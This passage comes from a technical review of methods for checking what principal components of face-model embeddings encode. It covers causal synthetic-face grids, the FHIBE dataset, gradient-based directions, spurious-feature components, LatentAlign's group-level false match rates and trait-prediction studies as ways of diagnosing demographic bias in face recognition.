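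Real photographs can be used to check the change without relying on a decoder. The researcher selects photographs at several scores along the component and measures their skin, for instance with the lightness and hue measures that Thong and colleagues used. If the decoded faces get 12 points lighter per standard deviation and the real photographs only 3, the decoder has probably exaggerated the change, or added it because pale skin correlates with something else in its training data. Real faces at different scores also differ in age, gender and lighting, whereas a traversal starts from one face, so matching the photographs on those attributes makes the comparison fairer.

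### Changing one attribute and keeping the others

The most direct way to separate skin tone from other possible explanations is an experiment. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) made grids of eight artificial faces, with two settings each for skin tone, hair length and gender. Each grid contained four pairs that were meant to differ only in skin tone.

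They generated 5,000 random faces with StyleGAN2, paid people to rate their attributes, and used the ratings to calculate a direction for each attribute in the generator's internal space. These directions overlapped, so shortening the hair also made a face look more masculine. To prevent this, they made each direction perpendicular to all the others. For example, if the hair direction is (1, 0) and the gender direction is (0.6, 0.8), one step along the hair direction also moves the face 0.6 steps along the gender direction. A step along (0.8, −0.6) still changes hair by 0.8 but leaves gender unchanged.

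The generator didn't always produce the change the researchers intended, so five people rated every finished face on each of seven attributes, including make-up, smiling and age, and on whether it looked fake. Balakrishnan and colleagues used these ratings, not the generator's settings, as the truth. They collected about 520,000 ratings in about ten hours, at 1.2 cents each, or roughly $6,200 in total.

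They used the grids to test two gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and one on FairFace. On real portraits of members of parliament, both made the most errors on dark-skinned women, which suggests a problem with skin tone. On the artificial faces, skin tone had a negligible effect on errors, while hair length, facial hair, make-up and age mattered. The likely explanation is that hair length and skin tone were correlated in the real portraits. Few of the light-skinned women had short hair, and the classifiers more often misclassified women with short hair.

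The same grids could test whether a principal component is named correctly. A researcher would compute each face's score on the component and average the differences between paired faces. If darker skin moves the score by 0.2 standard deviations and longer hair moves it by 1.1, "hair length" is the better name, even if the score correlates strongly with skin tone in CelebA.

Some unwanted changes remained in the grids. Longer hair sometimes came with a beard, and dark-skinned men often gained earrings when the generator made them look like women. Balakrishnan and colleagues used ratings of facial hair to adjust for the beards, but they noticed the earrings too late to have them rated. They also didn't collect ratings of lighting, so a direction based on people's ratings of skin colour could include some change in the light. A test for skin tone should therefore also vary lighting in the grid.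 StyleGAN2 also tended to produce Caucasian-looking faces, and nobody knows exactly which combinations of features it can't generate.

Attractiveness is harder to treat this way because it changes only when something visible does, such as the skin, the make-up or the shape of the jaw. Balakrishnan and colleagues didn't measure attractiveness, but one could ask people to rate it for each face in a grid that varies make-up, smiling and age. If changing the make-up changes both the ratings and the component score, the component follows make-up, and "attractive" describes how those raters reacted to the make-up.

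### Real faces with self-reported labels

Artificial faces can't show whether a component behaves the same way on real ones. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, published in *Nature* in 2025, describes FHIBE, a dataset suited to that question. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people, who gave consent, were paid and can withdraw their pictures at any time. About 45% of the images come from Africa and 41% from Asia and Oceania.

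The people pictured in FHIBE reported most of the information themselves, including their age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. The dataset also has labels for hairstyle, facial hair, cosmetics, illumination, scene and camera. A researcher can compute components from CelebA, project the FHIBE faces onto them, and see whether skin tone still predicts the scores among people photographed in similar light and with similar make-up. With about five images per person, a researcher can also make some comparisons within one person.

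The detailed labels changed how the researchers explained several differences between groups. Three face recognition models, including ArcFace and FaceNet, were less accurate for people with the pronouns she/her/hers, and the researchers traced this to greater variety in hairstyles. Models that divide a face into its parts did worse on older people, largely because they handled grey or white facial hair poorly. With only age or gender labels, both would have looked like effects of age or gender alone.

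Skin tone is the clearest example of an apparent attribute effect that may have another cause. Models that detect people in images were more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE and for lighter skin on FACET, another evaluation dataset. For one model, the difference on FHIBE was no longer statistically significant among images showing most of the body. Hidden body parts probably explain much of the original difference, although a real difference could also have been harder to detect in this smaller subset.

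FHIBE labels skin using the six Fitzpatrick categories, but Howard and colleagues' colormeter readings suggest that self-reported Fitzpatrick type is a poor measure of how light a person's skin is. Colormeter readings from the people in the photographs would be a better test of whether a component that seems to follow skin tone really does.

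## Do the components affect a model's decisions and errors?

Some components affect a model's decisions and errors, but explained variance doesn't show which ones. To identify them, researchers have included the model's output in the calculation in two ways that still produce eigenvectors one can draw. Another method searches recognition embeddings for groups of people whom a model often confuses with one another.

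### Directions that change the output

Take a classifier that gives each photograph a number, such as a score for smiling. The gradient gₙ at photograph n lists how fast the score would rise as each pixel got brighter. Putting these gradients into the covariance formula in place of the departures xₙ gives the average gradient outer product:

G = (1/N) Σ gₙgₙᵀ

If a photograph moves a small distance along a direction v of length 1, its score changes in proportion to gₙ·v. The average squared change is

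(1/N) Σ (gₙ·v)² = vᵀGv

This has the same form as the variance vᵀCv, so the argument for eigenfaces also applies here. Tansley, Massart and Cartis show in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) that the top eigenvector of G is the direction in which a small change has the largest average effect on the output. When this eigenvector is drawn as an image, the pixels that stand out are the ones the classifier responds to most.

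In the example with two cheeks, the first component made both cheeks brighter together and held 80% of the variance. Suppose a classifier detects light from one side by computing the difference x₁ − x₂. Its gradient is (1, −1) for every photograph, so the top eigenvector of G is (1, −1)/√2, which is the second component, with 20% of the variance. Moving along the first component doesn't change the classifier's output.

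G can mislead in the opposite way, because it ignores how much the photographs vary. A classifier may be very sensitive to a corner pixel that is black in every photograph, and G would rank that pixel highly although it never affects a decision. The product λ × vᵀGv avoids both problems. For a linear classifier, it equals the squared change in the output for a step of one standard deviation along the component. In the example, it is 0 for the first component and 4 for the second. For other classifiers it is an approximation, since a step of one standard deviation may not be small.

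In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues computed G for networks trained on CelebA's labels. They proposed that training makes G proportional to WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix. WᵀW shows which inputs the layer amplifies, so this would mean that a network learns to amplify whatever changes its output most. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Science* as *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models* (2024).

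They trained networks with five hidden layers on photographs of 96 by 96 pixels and correlated the entries of the two matrices:

| CelebA task | First layer | Lowest of the four later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.998 | 0.94 |
| Five o'clock shadow | 0.993 | 0.88 |
| Rosy cheeks | 0.991 | 0.78 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.989 | 0.69 |
| Necktie | 0.970 | 0.82 |

In the first layer, the correlation between the matrices before and after training was below 0.001, so the match did not come from the starting weights. The top eigenvectors of the two matching matrices also looked the same when displayed as images. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compare these images to eigenfaces, which use no labels, and to Fisherfaces, an older method that uses labels to find directions separating known people.

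The most useful result for studying bias comes from a network trained on 40,000 CelebA images to detect lipstick. It was 90.79% accurate, but the picture of its gradients highlighted the eyes. To check this, Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave every test face one person's lips, and accuracy fell by only 3.66 percentage points. When they replaced the eyes instead, it fell by 27.22 points, to about 64%. The network was therefore using the eyes much more than the mouth. Eye make-up could explain this, but so could any difference between women's and men's eyes, since Wearing_Lipstick and Male are closely linked in CelebA. Separating the two explanations would require adding eye make-up to the same faces.

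A different kind of model gave nearly the same pictures. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained kernel machines, which predict a label by comparing a new photograph with the training photographs, and used G to set which pixels count most in the comparison. In 12 CelebA tasks, the kernel machine's top eigenvector had a correlation above 0.99 with the top eigenvector from a neural network's first layer. The pictures may therefore reflect CelebA's photographs and labels more than the particular model.

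The link between weights and gradients isn't a law, however. Tansley and colleagues give a small counterexample in which a network adds up the positive parts of two inputs. Its weight matrix gives WᵀW = I, which treats every direction alike, but if each input is positive half the time, independently of the other, the gradients give

```
G = 1/4 × | 2  1 |
          | 1  2 |
```

whose top eigenvector is (1, 1)/√2. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, explain why the match usually holds and construct cases in which it almost disappears. They also derive an exact alternative for networks that have finished training with a penalty on large weights. It combines each layer's inputs with the gradients of the training error. Anyone who wants to know which pixels a classifier uses should therefore compute G directly instead of inferring it from the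 weights.

### Components weighted by the classifier

The second method applies to embeddings. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) applied it to networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They used it to find spurious features, which often appear with an object and which a classifier treats as part of it.

The last layer of such a network multiplies each number φⱼ in the embedding by a weight wₖⱼ for class k, then adds the products and a constant to get the class score. Neuhaus and colleagues kept the products separate, in a list

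ψₖ = (wₖ₁φ₁, wₖ₂φ₂, …)

and computed principal components of these lists using only the training images of class k. If v is one of the components and ψ̄ₖ is the average list, the component adds

α = (sum of the entries of v) × v·(ψₖ − ψ̄ₖ)

to the class score. The contributions of all the components and a constant add up to exactly the score, so it is possible to calculate how much of a decision came from each component.

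Even after the embedding is weighted, ranking its components by variance doesn't rank them by influence. Suppose ψₖ has two entries with the same covariance matrix as the two cheeks, and an image's entries are 3 and 1 above their averages. The image scores 2.83 on the component (1, 1)/√2 and 1.41 on (1, −1)/√2. Each component contributes its score times the sum of its entries. The entries sum to √2 for the first component and zero for the second, so the contributions are 4 and 0. If the covariance between the two entries of ψₖ were −3 instead of 3, (1, −1)/√2 would hold 80% of the variance and still contribute nothing.

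Neuhaus and colleagues therefore ranked the components differently. For each of the 128 components with the most variance, they started from a plain grey image and changed its pixels to increase α as much as possible within a fixed limit. They kept the ten images that made the classifier most confident of the class. This method requires a network trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to its input, because with an ordinary network the images would be meaningless noise.

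A person then looked at the ten images for each class and the training photographs with the highest α. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes. For hummingbirds, one component produced a picture of a bird feeder without a bird. A feeder was visible in 15% of the hummingbird training photographs.

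To confirm these features, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that contained the feature but not the object. They sorted nine million images from another collection by α and kept those that four classifiers all assigned to the wrong class. All four classified pictures of bird feeders as "hummingbird", even some with bees on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. A feeder can therefore be enough to produce the wrong answer, but these photographs can't be used to estimate how often that happens, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept only misclassified ones.

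They also removed the positive contributions of the spurious components from the class scores, without retraining the network. They measured success by the probability that a real photograph of the class gets a higher class probability than a photograph showing only the spurious feature. Averaged over 100 features, this measure rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while ordinary accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. The removed components had clearly affected decisions, but the measure stayed well below 1 because the network still relied on the spurious features in other ways.

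The same procedure could explain why classifiers trained on CelebA fail to label so many blond men as blond. One would compute the weighted components for Blond_Hair and look for a component whose picture shows feminine features without blond hair. Photographs of dark-haired women that the classifier labels as blond would help confirm that it relies on those features. The Attractive attribute is less suitable because there is no separate object whose absence one could check.

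### Similarity between strangers

A face recognition system compares two embeddings instead of choosing a class. For embeddings t₁ and t₂ of length 1, cosine similarity is t₁·t₂, and its gradient with respect to t₁ is t₂ (ignoring the rescaling to length 1). The average gradient outer product over many comparisons is therefore the average of ttᵀ, which equals C + mmᵀ, where C is the covariance matrix of the embeddings and m is their mean. If m is close to zero, this is approximately C, and the leading components are then also the directions in which a small change has the largest average effect on similarity to random strangers.

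The effect can be larger than explained variance suggests. For two random strangers, component i contributes the product of their two scores to the similarity, and the variance of that product is λᵢ². Suppose one component holds 5% of the variance and the other 511 share the rest equally. It then accounts for

0.05² / (0.05² + 511 × 0.00186²) ≈ 59%

of the variation in similarity between strangers. This doesn't make the component good for identifying people. If a component separates men from women, for example, it makes two men look more alike to the system, and so may increase the number of false matches between them.

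The increase can differ between groups. As in the calculation for rare attributes, let p be a group's share and g the gap between its average embedding and everyone else's. The group's average lies (1 − p)g from zero, so the gap adds (1 − p)²g² to the average similarity of two strangers within the group and p²g² to that of two strangers outside it. With p = 10% and g = 0.5, the additions are about 0.20 and 0.0025. At a fixed threshold, the smaller group would probably have many more false matches. With p = 50%, the addition would be about 0.06 for both groups.

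This calculation assumes that the mean embedding is zero. Whether it is depends mainly on the model, and probably on the mix of people in its training photographs. Running the component analysis on a balanced set of photographs would change the components but not the similarity scores.

### LatentAlign

The leading components won't show a group that is rare enough, even if the model often confuses its members. *Discovering Intersectional Bias via Directional Alignment in Face Recognition Embeddings* (Serna, 2025) introduced LatentAlign, a method that searches for such groups without using attribute labels. A revised version followed in March 2026.

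The method starts with a small seed group of photographs with similar embeddings, usually found by linking photographs whose cosine similarity is at least about 0.5. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the average of the group's embeddings, weighting each photograph by one divided by that person's number of photographs in the group.
2. Scale the average to length 1, which gives the direction v.
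3. Find the photograph outside the group with the largest e·v, where e is its embedding.
4. If that value is at least a threshold τ, add the photograph and return to the first step. Otherwise stop.

The weights, like the 1/nₚ weights in a component analysis, keep one person from dominating the direction. The diversity of the seed also affects which photographs are found. In CelebA, starting from four different Asian women in tennis caps led to more people in tennis caps, whereas starting from a single photograph mostly led to people with similar faces. A higher τ gives smaller groups whose members are more alike. For CelebA, Serna used values between 0.31 and 0.42 to get groups of about 50 to 200 photographs.

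Serna tested four recognition models (ArcFace, CosFace, ElasticFace and PartialFC) on CelebA and Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW). RFW has about 10,000 photographs in each of four categories (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian). The RFW labels for ten attributes came from a majority vote of five models that answer questions about images, and these labels agreed well with a manual check of 1,000 photographs.

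To measure how coherent a group is, Serna counted the attributes on which two of its photographs differ and averaged this over all pairs. A lower number means that the group's members share more attributes. For ArcFace and groups of about 100 photographs, the results were:

| Method | CelebA, 40 labels | RFW, 10 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 8.61 | 3.12 |
| k-means | 7.73 | 3.01 |
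| k-means using angles | 8.06 | 2.65 |
| DBSCAN, which groups dense regions | 6.94 | 2.13 |
| LatentAlign | 6.38 | 1.86 |

LatentAlign also produced the most coherent groups for the other three models at this size. In a separate comparison on CelebA, k-means did better than LatentAlign in one of twelve cases, with ElasticFace and groups of about 50 photographs. Serna argues that ordinary clustering tends to group photographs by person, because recognition training places each person's photographs close together.

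Serna examined four of the RFW groups: blonde white women, young Indian women, older Indian men with turbans, and Chinese men with moustaches in black-and-white photographs. To see what the groups' directions contained, he moved face embeddings along them and turned the results into images with two generators of different designs, Arc2Face and InfiniteYou. When he moved random CelebA faces towards the blonde white women, an attribute classifier rated them as blonder, younger and more feminine with both generators, while its estimate for hats hardly changed.

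The generators also produced some strange results. With Arc2Face, faces looked younger whether they moved towards the group of blonde women or away from it. Moving towards a group of women changed men's apparent gender, but moving towards a group of men didn't change women's. Serna also used very large steps, moving most faces 45% to 50% of the way to the group direction. If a face starts at right angles to that direction, going halfway lowers its similarity to the original to 0.71, the same as the step of α = 1 that seemed too large for a component traversal. Because v is an average of faces, the result is close to a blend of two faces, which could change almost anything the group has in common.

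The false match rates are the main evidence about errors. Serna set each model's threshold so that it wrongly accepted 0.1% of all pairs of different people in RFW, then counted false matches within each group. For comparison, he formed groups with the same description from the labels, as far as the labels allowed:

| Group | ArcFace, from labels | ArcFace, LatentAlign | PartialFC, from labels | PartialFC, LatentAlign |
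|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blonde white women | 1.5% | 5.2% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Young Indian women | 5.2% | 18.0% | 2.4% | 10.6% |
| Older Indian men with turbans | 15.2% | 21.5% | 6.4% | 8.1% |
| Chinese men with moustaches | 14.5% | 31.8% | 5.3% | 14.0% |

Across all four models, the LatentAlign groups had rates 1.2 to 4.4 times those of the labelled groups. The smallest difference, for men with turbans in PartialFC, is within the margin of error. A random sample had a rate of 0.57% with ArcFace instead of the expected 0.1%, so the comparisons between groups are more reliable than the exact percentages. The groups had too few pairs of photos of the same person to measure how often the models wrongly rejected a match.

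Some of the increase follows from how LatentAlign chooses its groups. If a group has n people with one photograph each, and their average alignment with v is c, the average similarity between them is exactly

(nc² − 1) / (n − 1)

With 100 people and c = 0.5, this is 0.24. Adding the best-aligned face at each step keeps c high, so it selects people whose embeddings are similar. A higher false match rate than in a labelled group is therefore expected, and Serna found higher rates in smaller, more tightly aligned groups. A fairer test would be to learn the direction from half the people, describe the group in words, and measure the false match rate for people in the other half who fit the description.

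The labelled groups avoid this problem, and their rates were already high. In ArcFace, Chinese men with moustaches had about 25 times the false match rate of the random sample before LatentAlign selected any of them. LatentAlign drew attention to the combination of attributes and added one without a label, black-and-white photography. That addition makes the group harder to interpret, because the higher rate could come from the men's faces or from the old photographs. Serna acknowledges that the method can't separate attributes from lighting, pose or resolution.

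LatentAlign's directions are not principal components. They are computed from averages without subtracting the overall mean, each describes one small group instead of the whole collection, and they need not be perpendicular. Principal component analysis would probably not find the same groups. The group of Chinese men has 100 of RFW's 40,607 photographs, so p is about 0.25%. Even with a gap of 0.6, the group would add less than 0.001 to a total variance of at most 1, while an average ArcFace component accounts for about twice that. A component analysis of the whole collection could therefore show no sign of a problem even if the model confused a third of the pairs in this group.

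### First impressions of real faces

LatentAlign's groups mostly share easily visible features, such as hair or headwear, while attractiveness and trustworthiness depend much more on the viewer. Steed and Caliskan (2021), in *A Set of Distinct Facial Traits Learned by Machines Is Not Predictive*, asked whether FaceNet embeddings contain enough information to predict such impressions.

They used computer-generated faces from earlier psychological studies, in which 75 students at Princeton University had rated 300 random faces for attractiveness, competence and four other traits. The faces were all bald, expressionless and white. The psychologists had described the shape of each face by its scores on 50 principal components and used the ratings to find a direction for each trait. The psychologists then moved 75 other faces along these directions to make 1,875 altered faces, in effect a set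 of traversals.

Steed and Caliskan trained a model to predict the traits from FaceNet embeddings. They first mixed the altered and random faces and tested the model on a tenth of them at a time. Then they trained it only on the altered faces and tested it on the random ones. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual values:

| Trait | Altered and random faces mixed | Trained on altered, tested on random |
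|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Competence | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Dominance | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Extroversion | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Likeability | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.98 | 0.13 |

The high correlations mostly show that the model could predict how much the software had altered a face. For the altered faces, the target was the size of the intended change rather than a new rating. Steed and Caliskan also split the data by picture, so other versions of a test face could be in the training data. On random faces, the predictions accounted for only 9% of the variance in attractiveness ratings. The students' average ratings were consistent enough to allow a correlation of about 0.92, so disagreement among the students doesn't explain the weak predictions.

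Steed and Caliskan tested the model on real photographs only for perceived competence, using pictures of candidates in American elections. The model's ratings did not correlate significantly with people's ratings of how competent the candidates looked. They predicted the winner in 45.7% of races for governor and 67.9% of Senate races, neither significantly different from chance, while human ratings had predicted 68.6% and 72.4%. The lack of correlation with human ratings counts against the model, but the Senate result hardly does, because it is close to the human figure.

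These results seem to conflict with those of Terhörst and colleagues, whose classifier predicted CelebA's Attractive label from FaceNet embeddings with 79.6% balanced accuracy. But CelebA's faces differ in gender, age, hair and make-up, all related to the label, while the random faces had no hair or make-up and no clear gender. FaceNet may encode many of the traits that led CelebA's workers to call a face attractive, but little about the differences among the random faces. The method may also be at fault, since it relied on only 75 altered faces. Steed and Caliskan don't rule out that a larger set of real faces would give a different result.

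The results call for caution in interpreting traversals in component pictures. Even if faces look steadily more attractive along a direction, and a model measures their positions along it almost perfectly, the model may be poor at predicting how people judge unaltered faces.

### From encoding to unequal errors

Linear probes can show that an attribute is in an embedding, but not that it causes errors. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from clustering by race. *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias* (2022) treats stronger clustering as a sign of more bias. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), accuracy tended to be higher for races whose ArcFace embeddings were more spread out, and distinct clusters seemed to help the model perform well on other races. Serna cites an earlier study by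 Glüge and colleagues that found simple clustering measures unreliable for detecting bias.

The calculation for strangers helps explain the disagreement. Two groups can be far apart and still have the same false match rate if they lie equally far from zero and are equally spread out. A group has more false matches if its members are crowded together. Separation between groups is therefore a poor predictor of unequal errors, and the similarity between strangers within each group is a better one.

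An attribute can still be linked to large differences in error rates. *Algorithmic Discrimination* (2019) found that two recognition models were very sensitive to gender and ethnicity, and that false matches were three times as likely in the worst-served group of women as in the best-served group of men. Two models are too few to show that greater sensitivity leads to a larger gap, and the comparison doesn't separate gender and ethnicity from other differences between the photographs.

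The consequences also depend on which people the system compares. Suppose it searches a database of 10,000 strangers with a false match rate of 0.1%, so an average person gets 10 false matches. If 25 of the strangers belong to the same group as the person, and the rate within that group is 31.8%, they add about 8 more. The person then gets nearly twice as many false matches as average, which is a serious disadvantage but far smaller than the 318-fold difference between the two rates. The disadvantage would be much larger in a database drawn mostly from that group.

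An intervention can test whether a component contributes to such a difference. One would start with pairs of different people and change one attribute, such as skin tone, in one face of each pair while keeping everything else the same. The synthetic faces in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) would suit this, since changing their demographic group affected the similarity scores of the models tested. If t₁ becomes t₁′, the change in similarity splits exactly between the components:

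(t₁′ − t₁)·t₂ = Σ (change in the first face's score on component i) × (vᵢ·t₂)

Suppose darkening the skin raises a face's average similarity to dark-skinned strangers by 0.05, and the third component accounts for most of that increase, 0.04. To see whether this causes false matches, one would count how many pairs cross the system's threshold after the change, and how many fewer cross it if the third component is held at its original value.

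A removal test can then show how much the third component contributes to the gap between groups on real photographs. After removing it from every embedding, one would reset the threshold to keep the overall false match rate at 0.1%, then measure each group's false matches and false rejections again. Repeating the test with other components of about the same variance gives a comparison. If the gap shrinks only when the third component is removed, and false rejections don't rise for any group, that component contributed to the unequal errors.
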